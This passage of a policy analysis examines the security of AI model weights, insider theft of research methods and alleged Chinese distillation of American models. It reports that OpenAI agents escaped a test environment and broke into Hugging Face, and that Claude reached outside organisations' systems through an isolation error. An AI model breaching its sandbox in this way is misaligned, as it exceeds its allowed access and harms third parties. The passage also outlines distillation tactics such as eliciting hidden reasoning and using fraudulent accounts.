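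Anthropic's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact grade, because an assessor without access cannot check who can read the weights or whether the alarms work. But the exact grade is less important than whether the protections would stop a state, which even a perfect SL3 is not meant to do. Gupta writes that Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods, and that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the level needed to stop such attackers.

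Technical difficulty explains why nobody is at SL5, but not why a company would fall short of SL3. In a 2024 press release, RAND listed seven priority measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and running programmes against insider threats. RAND thought all seven were feasible within a year, but few companies had introduced them. Like Aschenbrenner, Nevo blames the fear of falling behind rivals, and he adds that a company would bear only part of the damage from a breach. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, for instance, the company's peacetime profits would not fall.

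Two cases in the summer of 2026 raised doubts about everyday security practice. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that Anthropic then audited its own tests and found that Claude had also got into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had meant to cut the model off from the internet, but an error left a connection open in a handful of more than 141,000 test runs. The first breaches dated from April, and the company discovered them only in late July. Nobody is known to have stolen weights in either case, and a company may guard its weights far better than its test environments. Still, both top levels depend on isolation, and Anthropic's failed because of a simple mistake.

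According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. However, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The public learned of those leaks because copies circulated online, but a foreign intelligence service would have strong reason to keep a stolen copy secret.

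### Can only a government provide the highest security?

No company can meet all of SL5 on its own. A company can interview an applicant's referees, but it cannot consult classified files on foreign agents, and employment law limits what it may investigate. Thiergart and colleagues call their five grades of vetting the closest private firms can get to government clearances, but leave open whether that is good enough. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to test the defences of important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot match. He also wants the government to release anti-tampering technology for hardware that it has kept to itself. Under his proposal, the government would own full-scale SL5 data centres, which he estimates would cost tens of billions of dollars. This is close to the government-run AI project that some people advocate.

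Governments can also deter theft by punishing thieves, and only a government can credibly threaten another state. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. The leaders' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

This apparent consensus comes from a small group of people, though. Nevo led the RAND study and is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. Three of his co-authors on that paper work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations. One of the three helped write the RAND study, and the other two contributed to the Task Force's draft. They know the subject unusually well, but their agreement should count for less than if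 they had worked independently.

The government's own security record is a reason for caution. RAND lists serious breaches at several American intelligence agencies, including some in which outsiders obtained secret hacking tools. According to AI Frontiers, the NSA began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks only after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets.

On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US government agencies. The targets included systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that a US official told the Associated Press the CIA case involved no classified information, and that investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive elsewhere. China denied responsibility.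 Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that American officials and specialists found it unusual to see so many intrusions at once.

These intrusions are weak evidence of how well the government would guard model weights in a purpose-built site, because the CIA system was unclassified and none of the others is publicly known to be an isolated network of the kind that SL5 requires. The older losses at the NSA and the CIA are more worrying, because those agencies already had clearances, guards and counter-intelligence officers. But documents and hacking tools are usually small enough to fit on a portable drive or pass through a slow connection. A limit on outgoing data would do far more to protect a file of several terabytes, so the government's methods could work better for weights than they did for its own secrets.

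The government may lack the capacity to help. Nevo would give the cybersecurity agency CISA much of the work on vetting and access controls. Job cuts have since depleted CISA, and it has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years, Khaleej Times reports. The government's standards institute, NIST, has made some progress on standards, publishing a first draft on the security of AI data centres in August 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

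On balance, companies need the government's help to reach SL5, but the government doesn't need to take over the weights. It could supply threat intelligence, vetting and realistic test attacks while the companies keep running their own systems. Companies can reach SL3 without this help, and the government could require them to. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who helped to tighten the NSA's defences after Snowden, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

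### Signs that protection is failing

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has occurred. Thieves can copy a file and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

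As long as most thefts of model weights stay secret, the absence of news about one is only weak evidence that none has happened. To use invented figures, suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance that a state stole a frontier model's weights last year, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard by now if it had. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate of theft only to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.70), or about 28%.

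A sudden leap by a Chinese developer would raise suspicion of theft but would not prove it, since distillation, smuggled chips or good research could also explain it. A released model whose weights closely matched those of an American one would be much stronger evidence, but a careful thief would never release such a model. Kimi K3's poor results in hacking tests suggest that Moonshot did not have a stolen copy of one of the best American models, but an intelligence service could still be using one in private.

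Earlier and more useful warnings would come from inside the companies:

- Testers whom the company has asked to steal its weights succeed, or get close without setting off an alarm.
- Copies of the weights turn up on machines where the company's records show none.
- The company learns of an intrusion months later, or only because an outsider reports it.
- More and more people can read the weights, or managers keep granting exceptions to the rules.
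- The models become much more capable while the security level stays the same.

Detecting intruders quickly matters more as attacks speed up. In some attacks that used Artex, intruders gained privileged access to a network in less than three hours, according to an FBI alert described by Gulf News. Tools like Artex may also let criminals carry out attacks that RAND thought only states could carry out. A company that met the SL3 standard in 2024 could then fall below it even if its defenses hadn't changed.

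The models' growing capability is almost the only one of these signs that outsiders can see. Anthropic is reasonable to withhold the details of its defences, but it could let an independent assessor inspect its systems and publish only the resulting security level. That would reveal little to attackers and settle Anthropic's disagreement with RAND.

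## Protecting research methods and the people who know them

A physical limit on outgoing data can protect a file of model weights that is several terabytes in size, but it cannot protect a research method that an engineer can explain in conversation. Such a method might be a recipe for mixing training data, a way of rewarding a model for correct reasoning, or a change to a model's architecture that saves memory. An engineer who changes jobs still knows the methods she has learned, even if a court orders her to return documents. A rival may also discover the same method independently, but it will not independently produce an identical file of weights.

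Some leaks are legal. A Chinese company with an office in California can hire an experienced researcher and ask her to train its staff in Beijing, as long as she passes on general skill and no trade secrets.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that companies had to guard their methods to the highest standard years before they had to guard their weights that well. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would help China little, but that in 2024 companies were already developing the techniques the decisive models would use. He expected developers to run short of internet text to train on, after which more chips alone would not help. Those who got past this "data wall", for example through reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), would leave everyone else behind.

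Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although perhaps only dozens at each company needed the details of a given breakthrough. He concluded that companies could defend their methods by vetting and monitoring those few. His comparison with trading firms is only partly encouraging, because those firms can pay departing staff to wait months before joining a competitor. California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. Even Jane Street, his own example, sued a competitor in 2024, alleging that two former traders had taken a valuable strategy with them. The companies later settled.

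### What methods are worth in chips

A better method lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. Let g be the factor by which new methods cut the compute needed each year. After t years, a developer with the latest methods needs g^t times less compute than one who still uses the old methods. To find how many years of methods are worth as much as a compute advantage of R, set g^t equal to R and solve for t:

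years of methods = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If methods improve 3x a year, a threefold advantage in compute is worth ln(3) ÷ ln(3), or one year of progress in methods. If they improve 6x a year, the same advantage is worth ln(3) ÷ ln(6) = 0.61 years, or about seven months.

Estimates of g differ widely. Aschenbrenner's rate is 3.2x a year. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, which implies 2.8x a year. Their range of five to 14 months implies 5.3x to 1.8x. Some other estimates are about 6x.

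Much higher estimates, from 16x to 60x a year, describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. They include everything a follower gains from distillation and other ways of benefiting from the leaders' work. Because many developers do not disclose how much compute they used, a few unusually efficient models can change these estimates a lot.

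| Yearly improvement (g) | Methods worth as much as 3x compute | Methods worth as much as 10x compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 12 months | 25 months |
| 6x | 7 months | 15 months |
| 16x (catch-up) | 5 months | 10 months |
| 60x (catch-up) | 3 months | 7 months |

The same relation gives the value of a theft. Aschenbrenner's tenfold and hundredfold figures assumed a lead of two to four years in methods. Suppose instead that Chinese methods are nine months behind, the same as the gap in models when internal models are included. A thief who obtained every method would gain the equivalent of 2.3 times as much compute if g is 3, or 3.8 times as much if g is 6. This calculation should exclude the catch-up rates, because a follower makes much of that progress without stealing any methods.

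A two- to fourfold gain would matter a great deal to Chinese companies, which are so short of chips, but it is well below the roughly 16-fold American advantage in compute. Unless Chinese methods are much older than Chinese models, Aschenbrenner overrated methods relative to chips. This objection applies only partly to his data-wall argument, because the formula cannot measure the value of a new method that does something the old ones could not do with any amount of compute.

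### What the courts have established

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and whose trial The Wire China followed. From May 2022 he copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This removed the author and folder names that Google's monitoring software relied on. At the time he was talking to a Beijing start-up, which soon offered him the job of chief technology officer. By November 2023 he was in Beijing pitching his own company, Zhisuan, while an intern in California swiped his badge so that he would appear to be at work. In one slide he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

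Google's security staff noticed 66 uploaded files that December. An investigator questioned Ding by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Google discovered the rest three weeks later, after an outsider tipped it off about the Beijing presentation.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. That crime requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In August the judge found too little evidence of this and overturned the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets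 partially overturned* (2026). He let the trade-secret convictions stand.

In September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, as Miller reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). That was harsher than usual. The standard range was zero to six months, and the judge thought it did not reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

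Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is contesting his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), the department says MiraclePlus financed Zhisuan, and MiraclePlus denies it.

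So the convictions that stand are for stealing trade secrets about Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one machine. These are methods for building a supercomputer, not the learning algorithms that worry Aschenbrenner most. Nobody has proved that the documents reached anyone in China. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded them, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them.

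After Ding interviewed with a Chinese employer, a recruiter relayed the comment that Google's systems were so self-contained that its staff might not adapt well elsewhere. An investment firm later turned down the business plan because it left out too many technical points. Both reactions support the critics' view that stolen methods are of limited use without tacit skill, at least for systems built around one company's own chips.

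In 2022, Ding's partner in Beijing asked him whether any confidentiality rules applied to what he knew from Google's intranet. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents, but no longer covered a person's knowledge once they left the job. The law can in fact protect secrets that exist only in someone's memory, but a company can usually prove in court only that documents were taken.

A second criminal case has not reached trial. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom it accuses of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Staff found the device after about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors later said that his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations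 from throughout September, many about possible trade secrets, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer denies that he has covert ties to its government. The indictment charges him with intercepting conversations, a less serious offense than espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026).

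OpenAI said it had no sign that anyone took source code, weights or customer data, according to HuffPost Greece's *ΗΠΑ*. But a recording of the right meeting could reveal a research method even if no code was taken.

American companies also accuse one another of theft. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had stolen secrets through former xAI employees, and separately sued one ex-employee, as Chen recounts in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* (2026). In June 2026 a judge dismissed the case against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and could not try again.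 The case ended before trial, so it does not establish what the engineer himself may have done. It does suggest that companies will find it hard to hold a rival responsible for what new hires bring with them.

These cases are a poor guide to how much leaks. Ding left upload logs and whoever bugged OpenAI's conference room left a device, but a researcher who explains a method over the phone leaves much less evidence.

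### What Chinese companies discover for themselves

China's commerce ministry says the country's AI progress has nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, the Associated Press reports. A government accused of theft would deny it either way. DeepSeek's research papers are better evidence, because others can test their methods.

A model that writes a long text keeps a record of the text so far, which takes up scarce memory on the chip. In 2024 DeepSeek published a method for compressing this record, called multi-head latent attention, and reported that its V2 model needed 93% less of this memory than its previous model. That year it also published a form of reinforcement learning that needs fewer computing resources. The usual technique trained a second model to predict how well an answer would score. DeepSeek's technique, group relative policy optimization, has the model answer the same question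 several times and rewards the answers that beat the group's average. Researchers outside China have since adopted it widely.

DeepSeek used this technique to train R1, a reasoning model that it released in January 2025 with a public explanation of the method. OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model, o1, four months earlier without publishing how it was trained. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, so his remark is stronger evidence than a claim from the Chinese government would be. It also counts against Aschenbrenner, whose essay seven months before R1 had named reinforcement learning as one of the secrets that could keep China stuck.

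Still, DeepSeek's progress was not wholly its own. OpenAI has accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The release of o1 had also shown every competitor that reinforcement learning could produce much better reasoning, and researchers can search for a result with more confidence when they know it is possible. DeepSeek's best-known inventions save memory and compute, as one would expect from a company short of chips. American companies now keep most of their advances secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these Chinese researchers have rediscovered. For reasoning models, though, secrecy about the method seems to have delayed China by months rather than the years Aschenbrenner had hoped for.

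### What secrecy costs

The more Chinese companies can invent on their own, the more of its lead the United States loses by slowing its research for the sake of secrecy. If secrecy slowed American research by 10%, a hypothetical figure from Aschenbrenner that nobody seems to have measured, a rival that depended entirely on leaks would slow down too, and the lead would survive. But a rival that made its own discoveries at the old American pace would gain 1.2 months every year. If stricter secrecy also caused that rival a one-time delay of six months, five years of slowdown would cancel out that delay. Chinese companies are somewhere between the two, so the best measures are those that hardly slow researchers.

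Some safeguards cost little. Ding's laptop was connecting from China while his badge was being used to open doors in California, and Google had records of both. The software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day, too many for people to read, but a program could have compared the two locations.

Vetting delays hiring and intrudes on people's private lives. A single check at hiring would probably have missed Ding, who began talking to a recruiter in China more than a year after he joined Google. Checks would have to continue throughout employment, as Aschenbrenner proposes, and some researchers would rather work elsewhere than accept them.

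Compartments, which let each researcher see only what her own work requires, do more harm to the research itself. Teams repeat one another's failed experiments, and fewer people can see that two ideas fit together. Compartments can also fail. Alfozan is accused of recording meetings he had no authority to attend. According to Lohn, companies handing work to AI agents are now writing down knowledge that only their experienced staff used to have, and he worries that thieves will be able to copy it. But a company can lock and monitor written knowledge more easily than what its employees remember, and if agents do more of the research, fewer people may need to know the details.

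Paid waiting periods would suit a field that moves this fast. If China is nine months behind, a researcher who waits nine months before joining a Chinese company brings roughly what the company would have known by then anyway. California would have to change its law first, and an American court can do little about someone already in Beijing. Waiting periods would also slow the movement of researchers between American companies, which is one way good methods spread at home.

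The leading AI companies already publish less of their research. This makes it harder for outside researchers to check or build on the work, and it denies the companies' own researchers public credit, which many of them value.

The bluntest measure would be to bar Chinese citizens, or anyone who studied in China, from frontier research. The argument for it is that Beijing can put pressure on them. According to Lohn, China has used coercion as well as money to bring AI researchers back. But the United States depends heavily on these people. Among researchers at American institutions who wrote leading AI papers in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Many of those with Chinese degrees may since have become American citizens, so a rule based on citizenship would exclude fewer people than one based on education. Either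 rule would give Chinese companies experienced researchers, and neither would have applied to an engineer from another country, such as Saudi Arabia.

Lohn recommends the opposite policy, with more visas, more foreign students and a friendlier climate, because the United States has a good record of keeping the talented people it attracts, and he thinks its own unwelcoming policies have helped China's recruiters. That advice is compatible with strict vetting of the few dozen people who know a company's most valuable methods, if investigators look at each person's conduct, finances and exposure to threats. Banning a whole nationality would do far more harm and still miss most of the important risks.

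The United States has made the mistake of driving away an expert before. Qian Xuesen, an American-educated rocket engineer, lost his security clearance in 1950, during the red scare, and left for China five years later. He helped develop China's first satellite and its intercontinental ballistic missiles. According to The Wire China, one of Ding's employees compared their situation in 2023 to the hardships Qian had endured on his return, and Ding asked him to drop the subject.

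## Stopping rivals from copying models through their answers

A rival can learn from an American model by paying to ask it questions and training its own model on the answers. American officials call this the core of Chinese companies' strategy, but several researchers who build models think it explains a much smaller part of the companies' progress.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. The developer of the student takes three steps:

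1. Choose prompts that exercise a skill the student lacks, such as repairing software. A large set contains about a million.
2. Send them to the teacher, save the answers and discard the bad ones.
3. Train the student to predict each saved answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

In the third step, the training program adjusts the student's weights to lower a quantity called the loss:

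loss = −[ln p(first token) + ln p(second token) + … + ln p(last token)]

Here p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.1. Over many examples, the student learns to write like the teacher.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the technique in 2015 for models that recognise images and speech. They trained the student on the probability that the teacher gave to every possible label, not just on the label it chose. For a language model, the equivalent is the probability of every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who helped to build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies do not show customers these probabilities. Outsiders therefore have to train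 the student on the text alone.

The most valuable text to copy is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A student model can imitate every step of a worked mathematics problem, but it learns little about how to solve the next one from the final number alone. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. American companies therefore tend to hide the reasoning, and some copiers try to make the model write it out. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

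Distillation is most useful for getting a student model started in a field where it is weak. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A developer could collect a frontier model's solutions and train on them before moving on to other methods.

The gains from reinforcement learning are harder to copy, because the student model has to attempt tasks and learn from its own successes and failures. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the hard part of this stage is creating varied practice tasks and reliable automatic grading, which developers must do for themselves. Copying a model's answers also has unpredictable results. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that some teachers unexpectedly make the student worse. Anthropic warns that a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards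 against misuse.

### Permission, contract and theft

Distillation has legitimate uses. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects even to the phrase "distillation attacks". He wants companies to stop the abuse of their services, but fears that the phrase will discredit a technique that universities and small companies need.

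OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate, called breaking those terms a contractual violation. American companies and academics have also broken such terms, or worried that they were doing so, and Lambert knows of no action against any smaller developer. The Chinese companies are also accused of using false accounts to get around Anthropic's ban on sales to China.

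Theft is harder to establish in law. A copier pays for answers that the company chose to sell, and the weights never leave the company's servers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says that whether such answers can be trade secrets is a novel question. Fraud is a more exact word for what the companies allege. A computer-fraud charge for using false credentials may fit better, but an American court would struggle to enforce it against people in China. A Chinese compliance specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) thinks American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

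### The accusations

Suspicion of DeepSeek goes back to the release of R1 in January 2025. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service for developers. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs and found ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

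Anthropic published the first detailed numbers that same month. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about four fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic detected this campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

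The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that foreign actors could use such campaigns to release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that President Trump was about to visit Beijing to seek economic concessions, which gave Washington a diplomatic reason to press the matter at that time. A State Department cable later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

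In June Anthropic told the Senate about an even larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October study by the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), compiles Anthropic's figures. The last column of the table below uses Lambert's assumption that each exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

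| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The American and Chinese governments began quarrelling publicly over distillation after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on theft, and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026) reports.

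The best public evidence of copying is that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. K3 was therefore probably trained on text that Claude had written, but this does not show which Claude model wrote it or how Moonshot got it. Claude's answers also circulate on the web, so Moonshot could have collected them there.

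Claude Fable 5 is unlikely to have mattered much, because it had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3. Lambert concludes that it probably had no effect. However, MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that a prepared company could collect some answers in that time and use them in the last stages of training. Moonshot could also have learned more from older Claude models than from Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

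China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the charges lacked any evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. He also claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models, called the American position a double standard and promised to take "all measures necessary" in response to harm. The translator, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that the ministry denied the practice outright while arguing that it was common in both countries.

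The charge of a double standard has some support. American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over their training data, and Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But training on Chinese open-weight models is often legal. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that a Western developer may learn from Kimi, but may not use the answers of GPT or Claude in the same way. This weakens Washington's appeal to principle, but doesn't change how much Chinese companies gain from copying.

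American companies were also divided. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction, but no broad restrictions on distillation. Most had a commercial interest in avoiding such restrictions. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who trains models, and Meta released an open-weight model in August that it said it had trained using distillation throughout.

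### The September advisory and what outsiders can check

In advisory AA26-251A of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They said Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models. They judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed them.

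According to SecureWorld, the agencies wrote in the advisory that DeepSeek's campaign helped train R1 and V3, and they listed Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. All three came out after the original R1 and V3, so they could have contributed only to later versions. That leaves the older GPT-4 models as possible sources for the R1 release that startled Washington in January 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the number of exchanges. The figures in the table all come from Anthropic, and SCSP calls them "provider-reported allegations". Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, in some cases to particular researchers, and that other companies had seen the same behaviour. Another company or an auditor could test those claims if it had access to the logs. The advisory supports Anthropic's account but is only partly independent, because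 OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation and the agencies repeat some of Anthropic's findings. The agencies may, however, also have intelligence that they cannot publish.

Chinese publications are separate evidence of the practice. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese studies that openly discuss imitating the reasoning of Western models from 2023 and 2024. These studies do not prove the case against the six companies, but together with K3's tendency to call itself Claude, they make a blanket denial hard to believe.

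### How much of China's progress does it explain?

Copying lets Chinese companies keep closing the gap without paying for the research, computing power and electricity that a frontier model needs, according to the NSA statement in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

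Much of this evidence concerns what the companies took rather than how much their models gained from it. Lambert tried to judge the gain from the amount of data. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with the 20 billion his team used to teach Olmo 3 from examples. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model, but that the amount DeepSeek collected was too small to matter. Even 400 billion tokens would be a small part of all the text a model learns from, since DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion. But carefully chosen examples late in training affect a model far more per token than web pages do.

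DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows more directly that copying a stronger model's answers worked far better than practice for a medium-sized model. DeepSeek trained one version of an Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, and another only by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The first solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, and the second solved 47%.

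DeepSeek's full-sized model, by contrast, improved from 15.6% to 71% on the same competition through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to start from. The finished R1, which started from examples and went through further training stages, reached 79.8%. A company with a strong base model and enough chips for reinforcement learning can therefore achieve most of this improvement without training on another model's answers, at least in mathematics. However, the base model may already have learned some reasoning from AI-written text on the web.

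Beren draws the same conclusion about Chinese companies in general. Western developers pay firms such as Scale and Mercor billions of dollars for worked solutions by human experts, and Chinese developers could hire experts at home. They distil because it is cheaper and easier, so losing access to American models would raise their costs without stopping them. Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils, and Lambert builds open models, so both have reasons to defend the technique. But they have experience training models this way, and their argument fits DeepSeek's published results.

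The timing does not support the agencies' strongest claim either. By SCSP's reading of a chart of Epoch's capability index, the gap between the two countries shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the period covered by the advisory, and the gap widened in a year when the alleged campaigns were under way. SCSP rightly warns that "convergence does not establish causation", since earlier copying may have gone unnoticed and other causes were at work.

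Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent startups rely more on distillation than other companies do because they lack good data. If Anthropic is right about who was behind the accounts, its accusation against Alibaba counts against that explanation, because Alibaba has plenty of its own data.

A developer that copies a rival's model has to wait for its release, then collect answers, train and test. If the copier can switch to a new teacher model in a day, this delay gives the rival a lead of weeks or a couple of months, not half a year. The teacher's ability also doesn't strictly limit the copy's. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, from which he thinks it had learned. A Chinese developer can combine several teachers and then improve its model through its own reinforcement learning. But to overtake American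 companies, it would have to do that reinforcement learning better than they do, with far fewer chips.

In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford worries that the effect of copying will compound, because a copied model can help its new owner build the next one. This is a serious concern if companies sell models that are good at AI research. A company would deny rivals that help if it kept its best research model internal, where they cannot query it.

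Estimates of the lag suggest a rough upper limit on how much distillation helps. 80,000 Hours credited it with the whole difference between the expected lag of 13 months and the observed lag of six and a half. That overstates its effect, since published research, good engineering and hired staff also help Chinese labs catch up. Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that limiting both chip rental and distillation could widen the gap to about nine months, which implies that the two together account for two or three months. A reasonable guess is that distillation brings Chinese models one to three months closer than they would otherwise be, and more in new skills such as long tasks with software tools. Lambert expects the effect to shrink as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks stopping the distillation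 campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, which seems right.

### Account checks and hidden reasoning

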